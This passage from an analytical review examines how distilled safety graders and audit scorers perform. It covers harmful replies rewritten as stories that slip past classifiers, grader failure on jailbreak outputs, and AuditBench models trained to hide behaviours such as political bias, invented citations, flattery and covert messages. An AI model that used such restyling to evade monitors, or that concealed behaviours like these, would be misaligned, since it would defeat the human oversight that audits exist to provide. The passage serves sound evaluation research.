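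FutureProof on its own exaggerates the effect of unfamiliar answers, because the strong models' answers were also harder to judge. Even the untrained models, which had no training data for those answers to differ from, were 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on them. For the two 8-billion-parameter graders in the table, the trained versions lost about as much. The comparison is rough because untrained Llama scored only a few points above guessing, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

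RefreshAdvantage is better evidence because it compares two graders on the same answers. Graders trained on strong answers also did better on strong answers than on weak ones in eight of nine cases, even though the strong answers were harder for untrained models. So the training data does matter, but some of the gain from retraining may come from better data in general. Retraining improved Ministral-8B by 7.6 points on strong answers and 2.1 points on weak ones, so about 5.5 points of the gain are specific to the newer models.

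The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, the set of exam questions that Fiedler used. Graders trained on weak answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong ones, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, differences of about a point could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the shift matters more for long mathematical reasoning than for questions that depend on knowledge.

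### Updating a grader instead of replacing it

A developer who already has a grader might prefer to continue training it on new answers instead of retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with the DPO graders, training them for one pass on the strong answers after three passes on the weak ones. They conclude that this removes most of the advantage of full retraining for two of the three models, but the raw accuracies on strong answers don't support that conclusion.

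| Base model | Trained on weak | Training continued on strong | Trained on strong from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Continued training closed nearly half of the gap for Llama, about a sixth for Mistral-24B and none for Ministral. FutureProof improved for all three, but for Ministral only because accuracy on weak answers fell by 1.1 points while accuracy on strong answers did not change. A developer who tracked only the difference between old and new models would have mistaken this for progress. Continued training ran for only about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for a new grader, so a longer run might do better.

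Retraining from scratch did little harm to audits of older models. On weak answers, graders trained on strong answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than graders trained on weak ones. An auditor comparing an old model with a new one could therefore grade both with the retrained grader. Grading each model with its own grader would mix the effect of changing graders with any change in the models' behaviour.

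### New questions

The graders' accuracy fell more on unfamiliar questions than on unfamiliar models. To isolate the effect of the questions, Singh and colleagues kept the responding models fixed and compared grading accuracy on new answers to training-set problems with accuracy on answers to problems outside the set. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on unseen problems in 17 of 18 comparisons. Mistral-24B had the largest drop, 10.2 points, from 81.3% to 71.1%. Untrained models scored about the same on both sets of problems, which suggests that the unseen problems were not much harder.

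A grader trained on a mathematics problem may partly memorise the answer, but that would not help it recognise a claim of emotion. In other audits, a grader of harmful compliance might similarly learn what a successful reply to one particular request looks like. Mazeika and colleagues trained the HarmBench grader on outputs for every behaviour in the benchmark, so its published accuracy is for requests that were in its training data. Accuracy will probably be somewhat lower on new requests, and a developer can measure the drop by keeping some prompts out of training altogether.

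Every pair had one objectively right answer, so the experiments do not show how much a grader of manipulation or flattery would decline. The known answers also kept the grader from learning the teacher's wrong verdicts as correct. A developer without an answer key would have to rely on the teacher's verdicts on the new model's replies, and the teacher may grade those less accurately too. The strong models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have at most 70 billion parameters. The gap between them and the weak models is modest compared with the gap between either group and the models that auditors test now.

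A loss of a few points may matter little when very different models are compared, but it can determine which of two versions of the same model scores higher if it affects only the newer one.

### The same content in another style

Newer models differ from older ones in ability, length, tone and much else. To isolate style, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 replies, half of them harmful, from the labelled set that accompanies *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on chatbots. They had Mistral Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters, rewrite each reply as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story, with instructions to keep the meaning, the information and the keywords.

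To check whether the rewriting had changed the correct verdict, the researchers asked a person to label the new versions without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for 99% of the news reports and for all of the lists and stories.

The next table shows how many of the 100 replies each grader flagged, calculated from the published error rates. All four graders are models fine-tuned for safety classification, and a perfect grader would flag 50 replies every time.

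| Grader | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench grader | 55 | 51 | 48 | 39 |
| WildGuard | 55 | 54 | 54 | 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54 | 55 | 56 | 58 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 31 | 28 | 17 |

The HarmBench grader's results changed most. It missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form (12%) and 18 when they were told as stories (36%). Its false flags fell from 11 to 7, which could easily be chance. If one audited model answered in lists and another gave the same content as stories, their success rates under this grader would be 51% and 39%. Under Llama Guard 3, the storytelling model's rate would be slightly higher, at 58% against 55%.

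With only 50 harmful replies, the size of the effect is uncertain. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 50% on stories and from about 6% to 24% on the originals. The increase itself is unlikely to be noise, because the same replies appear in both conditions and at least 12 of them went from caught to missed. Even if all six original misses were caught in the new style, so that 18 verdicts changed one way and six the other, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. WildGuard's rise from 1 to 6 misses is weaker evidence, and the smaller changes in the table show very little.

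The HarmBench grader's criterion may explain part of its change. The grader's written rules exclude vague replies and replies that discuss a harmful activity without carrying it out. In the example that Eiras and colleagues print, a numbered outline of ways to infiltrate a government agency becomes an ornate tale about sinister forces. The tale names the same methods, but a grader could reasonably treat it as discussing the crime rather than helping with it. An auditor using the HarmBench rules might accept some of the changed verdicts, while one using the human labels would count them all as misses.

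Most chatbots write in the style of a thriller only when a user asks for it, and the graders were more consistent on more ordinary styles. When the content was turned into a list, the HarmBench grader improved, and no other grader's total changed by more than one reply. Fiction still matters for audits that include role-play. Akpinar and colleagues left role-play and fiction out of the Microsoft graders' training data, so auditors should test those graders on role-play and fiction first.

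People can also mislead graders deliberately. WildGuard, the grader that Eiras and colleagues found most accurate on the original replies, was one of the easiest to mislead.

### Unusual outputs from four models

Attacks on chatbots are a convenient source of text that no grader was trained on. A model under attack may partly refuse, lose track of the request, or produce garbled text that mentions the forbidden subject but gives no help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) uses such outputs for the largest human check of safety graders described here, and reports that the graders did only slightly better than chance.

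The researchers randomly selected 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and gave them to four open models: Gemma 3 with 1 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen 3 with 32 billion. They used five methods, ranging from sending the plain request many times to automated searches for a prompt that works. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. As in HarmBench, a genuine but failed attempt to help also counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 outputs themselves and hired annotators to rate the other 4,272.

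The four graders were the HarmBench grader, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. For the main test, Schwinn and colleagues selected 2,746 outputs so that harmful and harmless ones were equally common for every combination of model and method. Guessing would score 50%, and the graders' average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). When the requests were plain, the HarmBench grader correctly judged 45% of Llama's outputs and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

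Poorly chosen thresholds do not explain these scores. JailJudge's AUC on Llama outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the method used to produce them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and no threshold can make such scores useful.

Differences between individual combinations of model and method are less certain than the overall result. The 20 combinations average about 137 outputs each, so an accuracy of 45% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way and is not reliably different from 50%. Averaged over graders and methods, outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to grade than outputs from the larger ones.

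Errors in the human labels could also have lowered the scores. Schwinn and colleagues rechecked 90 of the hired annotators' labels and agreed with 95% of them. If 5% of all labels were wrong, equally often for harmful and harmless outputs, about a fifth of the outputs labelled harmful would really be harmless, because harmless outputs are more common in the full collection. A perfect grader would then score about 90% on the balanced set, still far above the four graders' scores.

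### Which outputs people labelled

The StrongREJECT grader first scored every output, and human labellers saw only those it rated above 0.5 on its scale from 0 to 1. Schwinn and colleagues filtered the outputs this way because most attempts fail, one of the methods made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. As a result, the labelled set leaves out nearly all the outputs that are easy to recognise as harmless, along with any harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed.

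StrongREJECT is itself a distilled grader, and selecting only outputs it flagged makes the test unusually hard for similar graders. A perfect copy of StrongREJECT would flag every output in the labelled set. On a balanced set, the copy would be right exactly half the time, however accurate StrongREJECT was on the full range of outputs. A grader whose errors were independent of StrongREJECT's would keep its usual sensitivity and specificity. A real grader should fall somewhere in between, depending on how many false flags it shares with StrongREJECT.

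The HarmBench grader probably shares many of the same errors, because the two graders' teachers and training data have much in common. The other three graders have different origins, but all four could react to the same features, such as a compliant opening followed by nothing useful.

The paper reports that 1,437 of the labelled outputs (78%) were harmful and 5,205 (22%) were harmless, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%, so either the counts or the percentages must have been swapped. It also states that the number of outputs fell at each step of the scale from 1 to 5. If so, the three harmful levels cannot hold more than three-fifths of the total, which rules out 78%. The counts are therefore right, and about 22% of the labelled outputs were harmful.

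StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was therefore also about 22%, even though Souly and colleagues found its scores close to human scores for every attack they tried. The two results are compatible because precision depends heavily on prevalence. If only one attempt in 200 produced a harmful output, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98.4% specificity would have a precision of 22%. In Souly and colleagues' test, replies that people rated completely harmless got an average score of just 0.035. A few high scores among them would hardly change that average, but over thousands of attempts per request, such errors can outnumber the real successes.

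### Why the same grader can score 90% and 50%

The HarmBench grader was right on 90% of the benchmark's validation set when Gao ran it, but on about half of the outputs in the balanced test. The way the outputs were selected could produce a gap of that size by itself.

In an invented set of 1,000 outputs with the same share of harmful ones as the validation set, 450 are harmful, and the HarmBench grader flags 438 of them. It also wrongly flags 88 of the 550 harmless outputs and correctly leaves the other 462 unflagged, so its accuracy is (438 + 462) / 1,000 = 90%. If StrongREJECT flags 50 of the harmless outputs, including 45 of those 88, and people label only what StrongREJECT flagged, the HarmBench grader will be right on 5 of the 50 harmless outputs, or 10%. It should still catch about 97% of the harmful ones. On a sample of these labeled outputs with equal numbers of harmful and harmless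 ones, its accuracy would be the average of 10% and 97%, or about 54%.

This shows only that selection could explain the gap, since nobody has published the real overlap. Other differences between the tests probably contributed. The validation outputs came from models from 2023 and early 2024, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, while the newer test used models from 2024 and 2025. Mazeika and colleagues also chose their validation outputs using their own classifier, taking equal numbers that it had labeled positive and negative, and they tuned the teacher's instructions on the same set. Both tests used requests from HarmBench, so new requests don't explain the gap. To separate the remaining causes, researchers would need to label a random sample of the outputs that StrongREJECT did not flag.

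Results on the other test sets suggest that accuracy does fall on new material, but by much less. On JailbreakBench's full set of 300 replies, which no grader had filtered, Chao and colleagues found that the HarmBench grader agreed with the majority of three experts on 78.3%. It missed 12.7% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless ones. Many of the false flags came from 100 harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. The HarmBench grader had trained only on requests for harmful behaviour, so it may have learned to check mainly whether the reply did what the user asked.

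The replies were clear enough to grade. The experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time, and Llama-3-70B, a general model given a written prompt, matched the experts' majority judgment on 90.7% of the replies.

The published figures vary even on a single test set. Mazeika and colleagues report 93.2% on their validation set, Gao measured 90.1%, and *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark of harmfulness graders, reports 82.5%. Gao ran a compressed version of the grader, but its verdicts matched the stored original verdicts on 98.7% of items, so compression can explain at most 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gap between the first two figures. Differences in how each team prompted the grader or combined the human labels may explain some of the remaining variation.

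| Outputs graded by the HarmBench grader | How they were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set, about 600 | Equal numbers that the developers' classifier called positive and negative | 82.5% to 93.2% |
| JailbreakBench, 300 | 200 replies to attacks, 100 harmless exchanges | 78.3% |
| JailbreakBench, balanced sample of 100 | Half harmful, half harmless | 83% |
| The same 100, rewritten as stories | Half harmful, half harmless | 75% |
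| Plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B | Flagged by StrongREJECT, then balanced | 45% and 58% |

None of these rows describes ordinary traffic, in which most replies are harmless and easy to grade. The last row is most relevant to an auditor who runs one distilled grader over a large set of outputs and uses another to confirm its flags. The second grader may confirm most of the first one's mistakes, so people need to check a sample of the flagged outputs. They also need to check some of the outputs that neither grader flagged, to find what both missed.

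## Trials inside alignment audits

In the attack experiments, the researchers knew to look for replies that helped with a harmful request. An alignment auditor often starts without knowing what to look for. The auditor has to find out whether a model has harmful tendencies that its developer didn't intend, and identify any it has. A small grader might help by flagging suspicious replies, or by using little compute to give a second opinion on a reply the auditor already suspects.

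Two linked experiments from 2026 tested a small grader in alignment audits, and they appear to be the only published trials of their kind. A researcher with the user name burnssa ran both, reported the results in blog posts and documented one of the models in *gemma3-12b-betley-secure-evaluatee*. In the first experiment, the grader had to distinguish the replies of a misaligned model (one that behaves in ways its developers and users would not want) from those of a harmless counterpart. In the second, AI agents could call the grader while they audited other models.

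### A code scorer on everyday questions

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect that Betley and colleagues described in 2025 as emergent misalignment. Using their published data, burnssa trained two versions of Gemma 3 12B, one on 5,000 programming answers with security flaws and the other on 5,000 secure answers to matching requests. Both used the same settings, so the versions differ only in the code they were trained on.

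About 1,800 examples remained, and burnssa used them to train two scorers, based on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, to output 100 for insecure code and 0 for secure code. The labels came from the dataset rather than a teacher model, but the scorers otherwise work like a distilled grader with a score head.

Both versions of the 12-billion-parameter model then answered everyday safety questions, such as whether deli meat is safe during pregnancy if it looks fresh, or whether to tell the insurer about a minor collision when selling a car. These questions drew on an earlier experiment in which an automated search kept the prompts that best exposed models trained on bad medical advice. Those prompts tended to offer specific options and an excuse for relaxing standards.

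The Gemma scorer gave the misaligned model's replies higher scores than the other model's, although it had trained only on code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when prompted to act as a grader, did not distinguish the two models. Gemma 2 2B, prompted without the extra training, did not distinguish them either, so the scorer's ability must have come from the code examples.

The difference was statistically significant but small as measured by Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, these values correspond to AUCs of 0.56 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. At a *d* of 0.2, an auditor would need about 400 replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A scorer this weak might help to compare two models, but its score for any single reply carries very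 little information.

The write-up also reports some more striking scores. The Gemma scorer gave misaligned replies 47 and benign ones 12, the Llama scorer gave them 82 and 35, and Sonnet gave both 15. These scores must come from selected examples, because an average gap of 35 points would be well above a small effect. The standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 100 can't exceed 50, so *d* would be at least 0.7.

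A verdict counted as correct if it matched the model that had written the reply, whether or not the reply was bad. No human labels were used. Many of the misaligned model's replies differed only subtly from the benign model's, for example in how they framed a risk near the end. Sonnet's low scores may therefore have been right for individual replies, even though they didn't help identify the model.

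The two versions also completed programming tasks from SecurityEval, a set of prompts that tend to elicit insecure code. This comparison was closer to the scorers' training data, and their advantage over Sonnet almost disappeared. The small scorers gave the misaligned model's code the worse score in about 66% of pairs, and Sonnet did so in about 64%. With 100 pairs, each figure would have a margin of error of about nine points, so the two are effectively tied.

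That tie may overstate how well the scorers did. When burnssa examined cases in which Sonnet seemed to have wrongly flagged the benign model, some of the code was in fact insecure. The "secure" training examples sometimes contained hardcoded placeholder passwords, and the benign model had learned to write them too. Sonnet flagged these passwords, but the scorers did not because they had learned from the same data to treat them as acceptable. The labels depended on which model wrote the code, so Sonnet was marked wrong for finding real flaws.

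The scorers also missed a more serious flaw in the benign model's code, involving a command that runs text as a program, which is dangerous if an attacker can supply the text. No training example used the commands `eval` or `exec`, and both scorers passed the code as secure, while Sonnet flagged it. It is odd that a scorer could miss a new kind of code flaw yet carry something over from code to advice about pregnancy. It may have learned a general sign of carelessness that shows up in prose, as burnssa hopes, or some other trace that the insecure training data leaves in a model's writing.

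The result also comes from only one misaligned model, and the best scorer belongs to the same Gemma family. Only one model was trained on each kind of code, so the significance test shows that these two models write differently, but not that insecure code caused the difference. Two benign models trained with different random seeds might also differ a little. Repeating the experiment with several pairs of models, some from other families, would address both problems.

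### The benign control

An earlier scorer by burnssa had learned to detect fine-tuning of any kind rather than misalignment, another case of shortcut learning. It was built using replies from models trained on varying proportions of bad medical advice and measurements of how far each model's internal activations had moved. The first results were impressive, but then burnssa added the model trained on secure code as a control. The scorer flagged the misaligned and benign models at the same rate on the SecurityEval prompts, and it flagged the benign model more often on the everyday questions.

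Invented figures show how an audit without the control would have gone wrong. Suppose the scorer grades 1,000 replies from each of three models.

| Model | Share of replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 10% |
| Model fine-tuned on insecure code | 40% |
| Model fine-tuned on secure code | 40% |

An auditor with only the first two models finds a gap of 30 points, more than 16 times its standard error, and concludes that the scorer detects misalignment. But the gap combines two effects:

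misaligned − original = effect of any fine-tuning + effect of the insecure code.

The benign model has only the effect of fine-tuning itself, which is 40 − 10 = 30 points above the original's rate. That leaves 30 − 30 = 0 points for the insecure code. If the benign model's rate were 45%, as in the everyday questions where the order reversed, the effect of the insecure code would be −5 points.

The same shortcut works on all replies from the first two models, so grading more of them or holding some back for a final test would not expose the error. Reading the flagged replies might not help either, since burnssa wanted the scorer to detect signs that readers would miss.

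The problem would be worse in practice, because nearly every new version of a commercial model comes from further training. A scorer that detects training would report every update as a move towards misalignment. Outside auditors usually can't make a benign twin of a closed model, but they could run the scorer on several past updates that they have good reason to think harmless and see how often it raises an alarm.

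Even with a benign control, a difference in misalignment scores can have other explanations. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, by xplorer1, repeated the original insecure-code experiment with a compressed form of fine-tuning and included a model trained on secure code. The model trained on insecure code scored as more misaligned, but mostly because it answered ordinary questions with programs. When asked how to make a quick buck, it wrote a web application, and the grader penalised the security flaws. Once xplorer1 removed the replies containing code, the gap between the two models largely disappeared. The misaligned replies that burnssa describes are in prose, so code is not the obvious explanation there, but a scorer trained to recognise insecure code should still be tested with code-containing replies removed.

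Prompted graders can make similar mistakes. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a grader that marked a reply as misaligned when the model only knew too little about electrical outlets. It proposes telling the grader what the model was fine-tuned on and which side effects to ignore. A scorer with no prompt would instead need examples of those side effects in its training data.

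The good and bad examples used to train the scorers need to be well matched. When burnssa added good and bad medical advice to the code examples, the scorers did about as well on code as before but much worse on the everyday questions. The good and bad advice differed in style as well as content, and the scorers apparently learned the style.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

The second experiment used *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which the right answer is known because each of its 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and another flatters every user. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on fictional documents describing the behaviour,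 and then used two methods to train the models not to admit it. Among the document-trained models, the stronger method reduced confessions from about 51% of test prompts to 2%.

An AI agent then acts as the auditor. In the original study, Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with the audited model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A prompted grader compared the guesses with the true answer, and one match was enough for the audit to count as a success. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool had another model write up to 100 text openings at once and returned the audited model's continuation of each.

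Success rates depend on how audits are scored. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which uses the same agent to test a different kind of tool, counts an audit as successful only if the final report names the specific preference, such as a liking for owls.

Many tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the auditing agents, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Some agents hardly used a tool, and others could not interpret its output. A tool could also distract an agent from a better approach. When agents had summaries of conversations collected by Petri, another automated auditor, they succeeded in 41 of 64 audits of a model that defers to users who are wrong, up from 17 without the summaries. But they succeeded in 37 of 64 audits of a model with strong views on animal welfare, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries also questioned the audited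 model about a third as often.

### What agents did with the scorer

Before giving the scorer to an agent, burnssa tested it on conversations with AuditBench models. The version trained on code did no better than chance at predicting Sonnet 4.5's scores, so whatever skill it had shown on the everyday questions did not carry over to these conversations. burnssa then continued training it on 413 replies that Sonnet had scored for signs of misalignment, making it a distilled grader with Sonnet as its teacher. The replies came from models with four of the 14 behaviours. On held-out conversations, the new scorer's output correlated with Sonnet's at 0.48, and its AUC for detecting whether the behaviour had appeared was 0.77.

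Sonnet also served as the auditing agent. It called the scorer in every audit, about six or seven times on average, but did not use it to decide where to look. The first call came 27% of the way through a typical audit, and 98% of the calls that the agent chose to make were about a single reply it had just obtained while testing its own theory. Because the agent had already read the reply and suspected something, the score could do little except confirm or weaken that suspicion. The agent reached its first theory no sooner with the scorer than without it.

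To encourage earlier use, burnssa changed the instructions to make the agent start by screening replies with the scorer. The first call moved up to 15% of the way through the audit, and the number of calls rose to about 16 per audit. The success rate was 60%, compared with 48% without the scorer. This 12-point gain would be large if it were real, but an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size requires about 270 audits with the scorer and 270 without, and this experiment was much smaller.

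The gain disappeared when burnssa ran more audits. For the larger trial, burnssa chose five behaviours that the agent did not already find every time and on which the scorer had seemed to make a difference. This selection tends to favour lucky early results, so some decline was likely even if the scorer had a real effect. Later, burnssa added two behaviours that were absent from the scorer's training data. Each behaviour had 25 audits per condition. The table covers five of the seven behaviours.

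| Hidden behaviour | In the scorer's training data | Success without the scorer | Change with the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves loopholes when writing reward functions for other AI systems | Yes | Low | Significant increase |
| Favours Russia's interests | Yes | High | Significant decrease |
| Invents citations | Yes | About 32% | +16 points |
| Fakes solutions to impossible coding problems | No | About 32% | −16 points |
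| Hides messages in data meant for training AI | No | Not given | +4 points |

With 25 audits per condition, a 16-point change is four audits and a 4-point change is one, so none of the last three changes is distinguishable from chance. burnssa concludes from the opposite results for invented citations and faked solutions that the scorer helps only with behaviours it trained on. The two behaviours started from about the same success rate, but the 32-point difference between their changes is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it could plausibly be due to chance too.

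The two significant results are somewhat stronger evidence. If the scorer had no effect on any of the seven behaviours, and each test had the usual 5% false-alarm rate, at least one result would appear significant about 30% of the time and at least two about 4% of the time. Either result alone could therefore be due to chance, but together they suggest that the scorer did affect the audits. The two effects were in opposite directions, which is why the average hardly moved. The theory that the scorer helps when the agent is struggling and the behaviour is familiar was proposed after the results were known, and it rests mainly on the one behaviour that improved.

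The decrease resembles what happened with Petri. In burnssa's account, the scorer seemed to draw the agent away from a correct theory about Russia. A mildly slanted answer on foreign policy may get a low misalignment score, and an agent that trusts the score may drop the right idea. A scorer with an AUC of 0.77 will often give misleading scores, and an agent that was usually right without it has more correct conclusions to abandon than wrong ones to fix.

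A single score also cannot identify the hidden behaviour, and naming that behaviour is the hardest part of the agent's task. A misalignment score of 80 could reflect false citations, flawed code or political bias. If the scorer works only for behaviours in its training data, the auditor must already suspect the behaviour, and could then test for it directly.

### Where the money goes

The scorer was meant to make audits cheaper, and running it can cost as little as one three-thousandth of what Sonnet costs. But the scorer accounted for only 0.01% to 0.02% of each audit's cost, while the agent accounted for 97% to 99%. An audit of about 40 rounds cost roughly 50 cents, so making the scorer free would save at most a hundredth of a cent, while shortening the audit by one round would save more than a cent. The agent still took about 40 rounds when using the scorer was voluntary. When screening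 was compulsory, it took 48, which raised the cost by 17%.

A distilled grader saves more money when grading is most of the work. *SAGE* (2026) describes one with 8 billion parameters that checks the relevance of search results and can deliver tens of millions of verdicts a day at 1/92 of its teacher's cost. An auditor who wants to grade every reply in a large collection of conversations also has mostly grading to do. In an investigation of one model, by contrast, the expensive part is the agent's reasoning about what to try next.

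A small scorer might still save money in an investigation by reducing how much the agent has to read. The best tool in AuditBench gives the agent up to 100 outputs at a time, and a scorer could rank them so that the agent reads only the ten most suspicious, as in a cascade. Scoring one reply at a time, after the agent had read it, did not test this use. The agent would also have to read enough randomly chosen outputs to notice behaviours that the scorer had never learned to detect.

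## From test sets to real conversations

Most of the graders described so far were tested on prompts that researchers had written or chosen. To learn how a chatbot behaves in daily use, an auditor has to grade real conversations, in which most replies are unremarkable and nobody knows the right verdicts in advance. In November 2026, Akpinar and colleagues reported how their Microsoft graders did on labelled test replies, then ran the same graders on three collections of real conversations.

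### The labelled test

The figures in the table are averages over the eight behaviours.

| System | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | Calls to the large model saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear grader | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 100% |
| Large prompted model | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Cascade of the two | 0.860 | 0.761 | 0.791 | 73% |

The linear grader comes within 0.03 of the large model whose labels it learned from. The cascade flags a reply only if both graders do, so it can't find any case that the large model misses. It is more precise than the large model alone because the linear grader rejected some of the large model's false flags, though it also rejected a few real cases. Some of the large model's labeling mistakes may have been close to random and averaged out in training, which would explain why the linear grader didn't repeat them.

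The order of the three systems is uncertain because the test has only about 190 replies and 890 labels, or roughly 110 labels per behaviour, and the rarer behaviours have few positives. When the team compared the linear grader with a small neural network, the difference in average precision could have been anything from 0.064 in favour of the linear grader to 0.054 in favour of the network. If the F1 scores are about as uncertain, the 0.047 gap between the linear grader and the cascade may be due to chance. Every score also depends on how one annotator interpreted the definitions.

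All the systems did worst on claiming emotions, with F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.58. A grader with precision and sensitivity of 0.55 would miss 45% of the cases, and 45% of its flags would be wrong. The large model did about as badly here as the linear grader, so distillation isn't the main cause. The annotator and GPT-5.4.2 may have disagreed about which statements claimed a felt emotion and which were figures of speech. A different teacher might do better, since Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with EUDAIMONIA's annotators about emotional expression more often than GPT-5.4 did.

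### Three collections of real conversations

None of the three outside collections had labels for the eight behaviours. Akpinar and colleagues had people review flagged replies from two of the collections, which gives an estimate of precision.

| Replies | Precision of the linear grader | Precision of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled test | 76% | 86% |
| DelusionEval, public part | 66% | 97% |
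| AICompanionBench | 38% | 76% |
| WildChat | Not measured | Not measured |

DelusionEval comes from the chat logs of people whose conversations with chatbots involved delusional beliefs. Its public part contains 177 replies and its restricted part contains 6,237. In the restricted part, the linear grader flagged 37.8% of replies for at least one behaviour, the large model flagged 21.5% and the cascade flagged 14.9%. The team could not check so many flags by hand, so nobody knows which rate is closest to the true one.

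The flags in the restricted part came in clusters. After a reply that the cascade flagged for encouraging attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to get the same flag. For claiming emotions, it was 3.6 times as likely. Akpinar and colleagues take this as support for tracking behaviour across a conversation instead of judging replies one at a time. But clusters would also appear if replies had no influence on each other and some conversations simply had a higher rate of flags. If a grader flags 20% of replies in a quarter of conversations and none in the rest, the average is 5%, and a reply that follows a flagged one is four times as likely as average to be flagged. The grader's mistakes would cluster too, since a user whose style leads to one mistake will probably lead to more. Different behaviours also appeared together in the same reply, partly because the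 definitions overlap. For example, "I miss you, please stay" both claims an emotion and encourages attachment.

AICompanionBench contains 7,637 replies from Replika, a companion chatbot, in excerpts that users posted on Reddit. The excerpts include role-play, which the graders' developers had left out of the training data. The large model flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming a physical body, far more than the trained graders did. Of the replies it flagged, 77% contained actions between asterisks, such as a hug, compared with 25% of the others.

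Either grader could be right about these replies. The written definition counts "my hand is on your back" as a claim to have a body and makes no exception for stage directions. But the team had excluded role-play because it wanted to measure how a model presents itself, and a model that narrates a hug at a user's request may not be claiming anything. The human review could not settle the question because its 100 items came only from replies that the linear grader or the cascade had flagged, which left out any reply that only the large model flagged.

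The cascade has the same gap, because the large model never judges a stage direction that the linear grader doesn't recognise. The cascade's 76% precision on this collection therefore doesn't measure how many replies with stage directions it dropped.

WildChat is the closest of the three to ordinary traffic, although its replies come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much older than the models in the training data. The linear grader flagged 3.2% of 10,066 replies. Most of these flags were for claiming emotions or consciousness, the behaviour that the graders judge least accurately. One flagged reply mentioned once having a Roblox account, which could be a false claim about the chatbot's past or a line from a story the user had requested.

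The other WildChat rates are unreliable. The paper gives 1.5% for the cascade and 0.4% for the large model alone, but the large model has to confirm the cascade's flags, so the cascade can't flag more replies than the large model does alone. The paper may have swapped the two figures. Even with the correct figures, an auditor could not estimate how common the behaviours are, because nobody reviewed a sample of the WildChat replies.

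### What a review of flagged replies misses

Reviewing flagged replies takes little time, since most of the interesting replies are among them, but it doesn't show how many cases the grader missed. Suppose a grader flags 100 of 10,000 replies and reviewers confirm 80 of the flags. The table shows two situations that would produce this result.

| | Few missed cases | Many missed cases |
|---|---|---|
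| Confirmed cases among the 100 flagged replies | 80 | 80 |
| Cases among the 9,900 unflagged replies | 20 | 720 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 10% |
| Prevalence | 1% | 8% |

The review does show that at least 80 replies, or 0.8%, meet the criterion. Reviewing the flags of several graders can raise that minimum, because one may catch what another misses. On the public part of DelusionEval, Akpinar and colleagues reviewed every flag from any of their four systems, which came to 91 combinations of a reply and a behaviour. No one checked the other 1,325 combinations, which no system had flagged. The four systems are also likely to miss many of the same cases, because two learned from the large model's labels and the fourth is a cascade of the other systems.

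Reviewing only flagged conversations can also make a grader look better when it misses more cases. If a developer raises the threshold until the grader flags only blatant cases, precision usually rises while sensitivity falls, but reviewers can measure only the change in precision.

### Why screening saves more on ordinary traffic

The cascade's saving is the share of combinations of reply and behaviour that the linear grader does not pass to the large model. The grader passed 27% on the labelled test, for a saving of 73%, and 2.9% on WildChat, for a saving of 97.1%. Far fewer replies looked suspicious on WildChat because it consists largely of ordinary requests, while the test consists of provoked replies with plenty of positives.

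The share of calls a screen saves depends little on how many true cases it catches. A screen that passed nothing would save 100%. The WildChat sample has 80,528 combinations of reply and behaviour. If 200 of them were true cases, a screen that caught 180 would lead to 160 more calls than one that caught 20 with the same number of false flags. That is 0.2% of the total, so the better screen would save 97.1% of calls and the worse one 97.3%.

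The saving shows that the linear grader wrongly flags few replies, since at most 2.9% of the WildChat combinations can be false flags. The number of cases it missed is unknown. Its threshold was chosen to catch 90% of cases among provoked replies and may catch fewer when the behaviour appears unprompted. Akpinar and colleagues warn against assuming that calibration carries over to live traffic.

### A suicide-risk classifier in a live product

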